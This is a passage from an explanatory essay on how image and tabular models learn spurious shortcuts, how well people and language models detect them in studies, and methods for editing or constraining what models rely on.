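For boats, the ratio was 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.28 for the network. If a boat fills a quarter of the picture, a ratio of 1.08 means that about 76% of the relevance lies outside the box, and a ratio of 0.28 means that about 46% still does. The boxes are also imprecise. For example, a box around a climbing aeroplane contains much sky.

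The contrast is smaller in the other classes. The network had the higher ratio for eight of the 20, including chairs, at 0.68 against 0.55. Averaged over all 20 classes, the ratio was 0.43 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.30 for the network. Boats, aeroplanes and birds account for about three quarters of that difference, and people often photograph all three against water or open sky. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the background far more for a few kinds of object and only slightly more for the rest. The paper's conclusion that the network ignores context is too strong for these figures.

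Water can be a reasonable clue that an image shows a boat, and a person looking at a blurred shape on a lake would use it too. It becomes a spurious correlation if someone wants to find boats in a repair yard.

The network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers filled the empty margins of wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. In photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced a band of plain blue, which the network learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output.

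Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when their program grouped the heatmaps. The context ratio did not indicate a problem either, since the network's ratio for aeroplanes was 0.09, its lowest for any class.

Networks can also fail much as the horse classifier did. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) reports that a harmful spurious feature can make a classifier trained on ImageNet predict a class that nothing else in the picture suggests.

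### Differences besides the features

The horse and boat results don't isolate the effect of learned features, because the two classifiers had different training. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. The network first learned to classify more than a million ImageNet photographs, including zebras and sorrels, a type of horse. The developers then trained it further on photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. If its training photographs ever included the copyright tag, the network already had features that responded to horses by then.

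The developers also shrank photographs further for the network, to 256 pixels on the longer side, compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier. The 2016 paper suggests that the low resolution made the texture of wool harder for the network to detect, which may be why it relied on the outlines of sheep. The small print on the tag was presumably harder to detect too, so the network might have learned to use the tag if it had received sharper pictures.

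To find out, someone would have to train both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same photographs at the same resolution. The network would probably be much less accurate with so few examples, and it might well rely more on background. Comparisons among networks hint that accuracy affects this reliance. On ImageNet photographs, GoogleNet relied on context much less than an older, shallower and less accurate network, though the two also differed in the design of their layers.

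Even so, the Fisher vector classifier labelled a Ferrari a horse. That error would be evidence against hand-designed features even if nobody had tested a neural network for comparison.

### Guessing which collection a photograph came from

Another test compares old and new features without heatmaps. Researchers mix photographs from several collections and train a classifier to predict which collection each came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, the classifier could do no better than chance.

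Just before deep learning took over, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used hand-designed descriptors to train classifiers to identify which of 12 popular collections a photograph came from. With 1,000 training photographs from each collection, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and it was still improving as they added photographs. On pictures from five collections, cropped to show only cars, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection favored side views, and another had many racing cars.

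These differences affected how well classifiers worked. A classifier for photographs containing cars had an average precision of 53.4% on new photographs from the collection it was trained on and 27.5% on photographs from the other collections.

Thirteen years later, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with huge collections gathered from the web, built partly to be more varied. A network trained on a million photographs from each of three collections correctly identified which collection a photograph came from 84.7% of the time. With six collections, it was right 69.2% of the time.

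Raw accuracies aren't comparable across tests with different numbers of collections. One adjustment is to calculate the share of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that a classifier closed. If a is the classifier's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, that share is (a − c) / (1 − c).

| Test | Collections | Guessing | Accuracy | Share of the way to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
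| Hand-designed features, 2011 | 12 | 8.3% | 39% | 33% |
| Hand-designed features, cars only, 2011 | 5 | 20% | 61% | 51% |
| Deep network, 2024 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.7% | 77% |
| Deep network, 2024 | 6 | 16.7% | 69.2% | 63% |

The adjustment accounts for guessing but not for the other differences. The collections were entirely different, and the 2024 networks had a thousand times as many training photographs from each one. The extra photographs alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy. With 10,000 photographs per collection and no artificial variations of them, the 2024 network was right only 43.2% of the time. The table shows that both kinds of feature carry information about where a picture came from, but not which carries more.

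*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) gives a much fairer comparison, because it changed only the features and kept the same 12 collections, number of photographs and kind of linear classifier. Features from the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest separated the collections much better than SIFT descriptors did. Learned features therefore made it easier for a classifier to use a picture's source as a shortcut, as networks did when they learned to recognise hospitals.

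Learned features sometimes transferred better to new datasets than hand-designed ones. Tommasi and colleagues trained a car classifier on pictures of toy cars and tested it on pictures of real ones. Its average precision was about 25% with SIFT and 93.5% with the network's features. The same test with cows gave 2.0% and 4.1%, when guessing would give about 2%. The learned features apparently captured something general about cars but little that carried over from toy cows to live ones.

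To find out what their network was using, Liu and He split one collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. On new photographs it did no better than guessing, so the earlier success came from real differences between the collections. They then degraded all the pictures to destroy traces of file compression and colour processing. Heavy blurring reduced the accuracy from 84.7% to 78.1%, and shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels reduced it to 68.4%. Such traces can't be the main explanation, though they may contribute. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines 47 pretrained image networks and reports that JPEG quality, as well as content, affects which pictures the networks represent as similar.

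Twenty researchers with machine learning experience did much worse than the network, averaging 45.4% even though they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. Some mentioned white backgrounds or product photographs, but many of their clues, such as the presence of people, applied to all three collections. A review of the pictures would therefore have missed most of what the network used.

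It remains unclear what that was. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) warns against treating high accuracy on this test as direct evidence that the collections differ in what their pictures show. Even if they do, a difference between collections does harm only when a later model relies on it for another task.

### Shortcuts that come with a foundation model

Many developers no longer train image features. They download a foundation model, keep its features fixed, and fit a small classifier on top for their own task. Someone who builds a truck classifier this way has chosen neither the features nor the images used to train them.

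Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined several such models, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. They adapted the heatmap method to show which pairs of regions make a model treat two pictures as similar. CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended on a logo printed in the lower-left corner of both. A related medical model matched X-rays by the writing on them.

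A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, so that the logo no longer indicated the type of truck, accuracy fell to 80.5%. For a network with the same design trained on labelled photographs, accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%.

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. Writing in a picture often helps to identify the right caption, so CLIP learned features that respond to writing. When someone reuses those features to recognise trucks, the classifier can rely on writing in the picture instead of the truck's appearance.

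BarlowTwins, another of the models, has a different weakness. It is trained to produce similar features from two random crops of one photograph. A person in the middle of the picture tends to appear in both crops, so features that respond to people help the model match them. When the researchers used it to sort 16 kinds of fish, its heatmaps highlighted the people in the pictures, not the fish. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% when they tested it only on pictures with people and balanced the number of each kind of fish.

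These losses are modest, and both classifiers still got most pictures right. The greater concern is that everyone who builds on CLIP starts with its sensitivity to writing, whereas the copyright tag affected a single classifier. A repair to the foundation model could spread just as widely as the flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost truck accuracy by removing the features that responded most to text.

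The same paper gives an example with no learned features. The researchers looked for defects in factory products using a simple formula that adds up the squared differences between a new picture's pixels and those of similar defect-free pictures. The formula missed only 4% of defects. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths away fine noise, it missed 26% because it had been relying on that noise. Anyone could read the whole formula, but reading it would not have revealed the problem.

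### Moving the object somewhere else

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on the background is to change the background. In *Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi took 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. A common version of CLIP was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy barely fell for some kinds of object, but fell by more than 50 points for three.

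The editing may have altered the objects as well as their surroundings, so background might not account for the whole drop. Most users will also never submit an image as difficult as a swan in a living room. But the variation between objects fits the older findings about boats and aeroplanes, where classifiers relied on background heavily for a few classes and only slightly for many.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at CLIP's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They grouped similar regions of each picture, hid one group at a time, and measured how much the picture's match with the chosen label weakened. By this measure, background caused only 9.1% of the mistakes. Confusion between similar things, such as two kinds of ape, accounted for 46.6%.

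The low figure and the large drop are compatible because the 9.1% covers only wrong answers. On ordinary photographs the background usually points to the right label, so a model that relies on it will usually be right. In one example from the paper, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. That picture counts as a success in any accuracy figure, and relying on the water would cause a mistake only if the bird were somewhere dry.

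## Whether people notice a bad input when they can see it

Anyone who learned that CLIP had identified the water ouzel by the water could object, even though the label was right. In most of the cases so far, people found such errors by examining a finished model. For example, the doctors who approved asthma as an input questioned it only after the team showed them a rule about it. If protection against these errors comes mainly from examining models, it depends on how often people notice that something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people models with known flaws.

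These experiments measure different abilities: recognising a bad input when asked to look for one, finding one without a hint, and acting on it by removing the input or refusing to use the model. People are good at recognising bad inputs when asked but much worse at finding them unprompted, and those who have doubts often approve the model anyway.

### Recognising a bad input on request

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asked people with no training in machine learning to repair a text classifier. It sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, partly by using words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

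To show which words mattered, the researchers used LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many copies of an input with random parts hidden, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the model's prediction for it, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible part and a 0 for each hidden part. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

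LIME also works on pictures. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a wolf, and the chance falls to 80% with the animal greyed out, 10% with the snow greyed out and 0% with both greyed out. LIME would give the snow a weight of 0.8 and the animal a weight of 0.1, so it would highlight the snow.

For the text classifier, ten people recruited online each read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately without each person's marked words, then gave each of the ten new versions to five more people. After a third round they had 250 versions, which did much better than the original on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. Each round took a participant an average of 3.6 minutes, or about two seconds per word. The participants largely agreed on what to remove, and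 at least half of them picked 174 of the roughly 200 deleted words.

That this took so little time suggests people need less than five minutes per input when an input is plainly irrelevant. But they were told to look for bad words, and "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. A quick reader would probably have kept asthma, because it is related to pneumonia.

### Finding one without a hint

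Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice a bad input unprompted. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one advanced course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones labeled a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

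The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Ten of the 27 trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow or the background. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. This time three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

Nobody had told the students about the snow, but they had a good deal of help noticing it. Both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to the snow, and the students had to say how the classifier worked. Being asked a second time may also have led some of them to reconsider, and no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations. A shortcut in ordinary test data is harder to spot because it may cause no mistakes.

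Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared people who received a warning with people who did not. They trained image models to rely on an artificial clue, such as a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the clue, they added it to pictures that lacked it, and counted the model as flawed only if its answer changed to the category linked to the clue more than 85% of the time.

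They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge models that identified dog breeds. A random selection of the participants learned that the model might be using spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a heatmap of the pixels that affected the answer
- TCAV, which scores how strongly a model responds to a concept that somebody has named and illustrated with examples
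- influence functions, which rank the training pictures that most affected the answer

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
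| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, no group's median rating of the flawed model fell below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not already suspect the clue. That is slightly harsh, since with SmoothGrad and TCAV the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the flawed one, but a rating of 3 probably wouldn't stop anyone from using a model.

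The only group to reject the flawed model had both a warning and TCAV. Somebody has to name a concept before TCAV can test it, so using it is rather like writing a list of inputs for a model that never had one. The difficult part is thinking to test a concept such as "hospital tag" in the first place.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined the heatmaps directly, using hand X-rays from which a model estimated a child's stage of bone development. When a picture contained the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps generally highlighted it, but a sound model's heatmaps often did too, even though that model did not use the tag. On pictures without the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps could not highlight it. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when the researchers were looking for it. LIME has a similar limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding patches of a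 picture cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for how well any kind of explanation can do this. A high score would support using explanations in automated checks, but a person looking at a few heatmaps could still miss a difference that a program can measure.

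### Readable models with planted flaws

Heatmaps are a poor substitute for named variables, so people might do better with a table of data and a readable model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a table of 1994 US census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model of the kind that Caruana, one of the study's researchers, had used for pneumonia. The other five used a less readable model with SHAP, software that explains predictions with Shapley values.

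The researchers had damaged the data in ways that data scientists often meet at work. They changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which produced a sharp spike at 38 in the age chart. They also gave federal employees three different job labels, included education twice under different names, and divided working hours into arbitrary bands.

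Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Three noticed the duplicated education column, three noticed the arbitrary bands and one noticed the duplicated job labels. The participants made 11 of 44 possible discoveries, or 25%, although the researchers had asked about each of these variables and counted any sign of confusion as a discovery. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

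Participants did much better when the researchers came close to naming the problem in their question. When the researchers asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, ten of the 11 participants doubted it. When the researchers asked them to use 20 wrong predictions to work out how to improve the model, eight realised that 20 were too few.

This was a small study, and participants spent an hour with an unfamiliar table rather than months on a project. But it weakens the argument that named variables protect a model, because they had named variables, charts, professional experience and a question about each flawed column. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

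*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether a simpler model would help. Members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments using predictions from a weighted-sum model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used two variables for some people and eight for others, and only some people could see its weights.

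The two-variable model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but the researchers included an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000, making the prediction far too high.

People who could see the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who could see a model's weights were less likely than the others to correct the inflated price. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices typical of the whole country, had the same result.

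In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers told some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

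The flaw here differs from a shortcut, since bathrooms are a sensible input and the model only ignored how they relate to bedrooms. The experiments also tested whether people would correct a prediction, not whether they would object to the model. Reading the model did help the researchers, who saw from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and invented the strange apartment to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a model they could not read. A readable model seems more useful to someone looking for ways it could fail than to someone who only wants an answer.

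### Acting on a doubt

People who notice a problem don't always reject the model. After seeing the explanations, only two of Ribeiro and colleagues' students failed to mention the snow, but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one must have mentioned the snow and trusted the classifier anyway. Most of the students drew the right conclusion, but this was an easy case because nobody had spent months building the classifier or needed it to work.

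Kaur and colleagues found a wider gap in a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. The participants saw charts from the same damaged census data and rated whether the model was ready for use. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the variable names in some charts so that the least important variables appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to write down a suspicion, and they did not rate the model significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds were willing to use it.

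Their written answers give some idea of why. Many relied on their general experience or on the accuracy figures. Others made up reasons for what they saw. One participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were likely to inherit assets. Only 1.9% accurately described the scale on the single-variable charts, and almost half misunderstood it completely. People who used the additive model did read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which is a point in favour of readable models.

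The exceptions treated the charts as a reason to investigate. One asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" These participants tended to argue against using the model. The survey can't show whether they would have won that argument at work, where someone else may make the decision.

### Knowledge and a stake in the result

These experiments may underestimate what a hospital team would catch, because the participants didn't know the subject and had no stake in the result. A doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for a patient with pneumonia, while a crowd worker paid $2.50 to price apartments has little reason to think hard.

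However, a lack of specialised knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Nobody needs training in economics to wonder why incomes jump at exactly 38, or to see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. People missed things they would probably have understood at once if someone had pointed them out. Knowledge matters more for an input such as asthma, where an outsider might see the curve and not know it was strange.

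Experience with machine learning helps a little. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used it for longer gave the model lower ratings. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to explore data about Titanic passengers. The experts began with their own hypotheses and used the explanations selectively. The novices tended to let the explanations guide them, which put them at greater risk of overreliance.

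The novices nevertheless answered more of the ten questions about the data and model correctly than the experts did (80.9% against 74.2%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, the questions tested how well people interpreted explanations, which is a different skill from doubting a model. Experts who skim the charts may score lower on such questions but still be more likely to doubt a faulty model.

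Recruiting real experts is difficult. Naqvi and colleagues abandoned their first attempt, which had attracted 400 high-scoring volunteers, because most of those they interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The more general finding, that people misuse tools of this kind and trust them too much, has lasted, though. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies that found this in both practitioners and lay users.

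None of the four main experiments tested doctors on a medical model, though the hospital cases involve people with both knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Doctors recognised the asthma problem when asked, but the race multiplier in the kidney equation and the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model stayed in use for years. These cases are not a fair sample, because a doctor who ignores a bad prediction leaves no record.

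Doctors might do better than the apartment buyers because they have often formed an opinion of the patient before looking at a score. This makes them similar to the participants who estimated each price before seeing the model, and those participants were no worse at correcting the model when they could see its weights. But having an earlier opinion would help mainly when a prediction is clearly wrong for one patient, and would not reveal an error that shifts many predictions slightly.

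A reviewer's stake in the outcome can also make the review less careful. A developer who has promised a finished model by Friday has a strong incentive to decide that the spike at 38 makes sense.

### Language models as readers

People may miss a strange curve because they are tired, hurried or looking at something else, so researchers have tried using language models to check the curves. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) proposed having language models read additive models one curve at a time, so that the whole model never has to fit into a single prompt.

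Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested how well this worked with GPT-4, now an old model. They turned 31 curves into text and asked it simple questions about them. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves, and recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, read 3 of the 75 values correctly.

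They also asked GPT-4 to look for surprises in the pneumonia data. Its answer included a drop in the predicted risk of death when creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, rose above about 5, and another drop above about 10.4. The answer gave two possible explanations: there might be too few such patients to learn from, or very sick patients might have received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

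This evidence comes from one answer and one clinician, and the researchers had asked GPT-4 for surprises. GPT-4 could also have learned the explanation about aggressive care from published papers that described the pneumonia data, although the data itself had never been on the internet. To check that GPT-4 was reading the curves and not just repeating what it had learned in training, the researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that the altered model predicted better survival for men, and called this counterintuitive.

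Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a much larger test with a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on patients from an international stroke trial, using 25 named variables to predict death or disability. They then made 24 flawed copies by adding an error to the score, and had GPT-6 Astra examine each of the 32 models three times. GPT-6 Astra could invent patients and request their scores, but could not see how a model worked.

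The researchers introduced three kinds of error. In some copies, they lowered the score by one point for one group of patients, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. In others, they added an abrupt step, for example at a certain age. In the rest, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor. For example, a factor that had raised the score by half a point would now lower it by half a point. This last error closely resembles the asthma error.

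GPT-6 Astra found the planted error in 69 of 72 attempts, typically in about 15 minutes. All three failures were on the same error, the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful attempts, it listed the planted error first. It did far better than the data scientists did with the census data, although the tasks were different and the planted errors were large.

The prompt also gave GPT-6 Astra a substantial hint. It did not mention planted errors, but it listed the kinds of problem to look for: groups with the wrong risk, effects that contradict medical knowledge, and abrupt steps. The model still had to find the variable on its own. The researchers also wrote a conventional program for these three kinds of error, and it found all 24 with the help of a list of established risk factors. The main advantage of a language model here is that nobody has to write such a program or list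 for it.

False alarms were common. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something the model really did, but the effect was too small to count. The typical one was a step of 0.15 points, which would raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

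GPT-6 Astra also listed more problems for the sound models (an average of 17 per attempt) than for the flawed ones (an average of 10). A doctor given such a list would have to decide which items mattered, and might soon stop reading.

This required inputs with meanings, but not readable models. GPT-6 Astra could change an invented patient from "no atrial fibrillation" to "atrial fibrillation" and check whether the predicted risk went up, as a doctor would expect. It could learn nothing comparable by changing one pixel of an X-ray. When Liu and Yang also let it inspect the weights of two neural networks, its description of the networks hardly improved.

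GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at identifying which unexpected relationships were true of patients. It listed 601 in the sound models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of variables chosen at random. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each reported problem against the model before a person sees it, and that any supposed discovery be checked against patient data.

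The asthma pattern would pass both checks because it was real. A language model would probably flag it as contrary to medical knowledge, but someone would still have to know how the hospital planned to use the score.

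## Letting people choose what a trained model relies on

Before a hospital uses a pneumonia score to decide who goes home, someone has to remove the misleading effect of asthma from it. Developers now have several ways to make such repairs. In each, a person judges the relevance of a stretch of a curve, a named concept, a patch of a picture or a feature inside a network. Developers once made a similar judgement when they listed a model's inputs, but with most of these methods the person judges patterns the model has already learned.

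### Redrawing a curve

An additive model has a separate curve for each variable, so a person can correct one without touching the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free program that shows each curve and lets people flatten, smooth or delete any part of it. Wang and colleagues used it with a doctor to edit an additive model of the 14,199 pneumonia patients. They deleted the effect of asthma, so having asthma no longer lowered the predicted risk, though they note that it arguably should raise the risk. The doctor could tell that the old effect was dangerous, but nobody could work out from the hospital records how large the correct effect should be.

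The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as patients 30 years younger. The team didn't want to deny care to very old people on so little evidence, so they raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones. On a sample of 5,000 patients, this lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the edited model wrongly predicted that two survivors would die.

The loss was tiny partly because the edit affected only 28 people in the sample. A good edit can also lower a model's measured accuracy. Asthmatic patients in the records died less often, so deleting that effect should make the model slightly less accurate on those records. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on existing data as a secondary measure. They think the proper test is how the edited model performs in its intended use, which they had not yet measured.

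A second example shows how much an editor needs to know. A doctor on the team had trained a model on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk rose with breathing rate but had several dips, which made no medical sense. The simplest repair would have been to draw a straight line through the dips, but the doctor objected that this would erase the plateau at moderately fast breathing rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis. The team instead used a tool that removes dips while changing the curve as little as possible. This edit meets all four conditions for a safety review, although it happened after training.

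People with less knowledge of the field may disagree about what needs fixing. Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment, in which applicants with almost no debt looked slightly riskier than those with a little. Five said this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of credit. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another was unwilling to change it without asking finance experts.

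One participant worried that the program would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked. The program records every edit and makes users confirm their edits before saving, which would help an auditor but wouldn't stop a bad edit. The method also depends on somebody opening the faulty curve and recognising the fault, which people often fail to do.

### Predicting named concepts first

An X-ray network has no named inputs, so it has no curves to edit. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to first predict a set of named concepts from the image and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the networks predicted ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3.

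People choose the concepts before training, and somebody has to label the training pictures with them. Let x be a picture, y the correct answer and c₁ to cₖ the correct concept values. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts, and a second part, f, turns them into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training both parts together means minimising this sum over all the training pictures:

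Σₙ [ L(f(g(xₙ)), yₙ) + λ Σⱼ Cⱼ(gⱼ(xₙ), cₙⱼ) ]

L measures the error in the answer, and Cⱼ measures the error in concept j. λ sets how much the concept errors count in training. If λ is zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training, and nothing makes the model's intermediate values correspond to bone spurs or any other concept.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. This is not very surprising, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. The loss of accuracy could be much larger on tasks where nobody can write down a good list of concepts.

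A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can overrule it and see how the model's answer changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with the correct values, the typical error in grading knees fell from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They took the corrections from existing labels, so they did not test whether a busy radiologist would spot the mistakes.

They also tested whether the list stopped the network from using the background as a shortcut. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the bottleneck networks 48% to 50%. The bottleneck helps because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the network sees black wings against many backgrounds. But an error rate near 50% is more than twice the rate for the same kinds of network on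 the original photographs. Pasted pictures may be harder for other reasons, but the background probably still had a good deal of influence.

A model limited to the listed concepts can still rely on a shortcut in two ways. First, the network may recognise a concept by the wrong sign. If most of the training X-rays with bone spurs came from one hospital, the network could report a spur whenever it detected that hospital's metal marker. A test on similar X-rays would still show excellent accuracy for the concept, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge.

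The second way is subtler, because a predicted concept is a number and can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a network outputs 0.90 for a bone spur at one hospital and 0.99 for the same kind of spur at another. Both mean "yes" and add little to the concept error, but f can use the difference to distinguish the hospitals and predict a higher grade at whichever one has sicker patients.

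The network's design doesn't prevent this. A concept bottleneck gives each concept its own place in the network, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, but training that place to predict the concept doesn't keep other information out. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the second part relies on the extra information instead of the concepts, which undermines people's interpretations and corrections of the concepts. Koh and colleagues saw something like this when they set λ very low for the knees. Replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones made the grades slightly worse.

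Training the two parts separately removes much of the second problem. If f learns only from the correct labels, which contain no trace of the scanner, it never learns to use such traces. For the birds, separate training raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Some of the joint version's accuracy may therefore have come from information that was not on the list, although the separately trained f also had no chance to adapt to the first part's mistakes.

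The other main drawback is the number of labels required. Labeling ten concepts in each of 36,369 knee X-rays takes over 360,000 labels. Koh and colleagues could use labels that radiologists had already provided for a large study of arthritis, but most developers have nothing comparable. Later versions of the method don't need hand labels, but then nobody has checked each image to confirm that what the model calls a "bone spur" is one.

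### Marking what a network should ignore

Sometimes a person can't list everything a network should use but can point to something it shouldn't. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people in mind who would mark the irrelevant parts of training examples. Training then penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The quantity to minimise is

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

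The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to category k and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that category. The last term discourages large values of the network's adjustable numbers θ. The middle term is new. In it, Aₙᵢ is 1 if somebody has marked pixel i of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the derivative is the rate at which the log probabilities change when that pixel gets slightly brighter.

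With λ₁ at 1,000, a marked pixel with a slope of 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the total, while an unmarked pixel adds nothing. Giving the correct category a probability of only 67% adds the same amount, so training pushes the marked pixel's slope strongly toward zero.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. A network that recognised 96% of ordinary digits got only 55% of the test pictures right. After the researchers marked the squares in every training picture, accuracy returned to normal.

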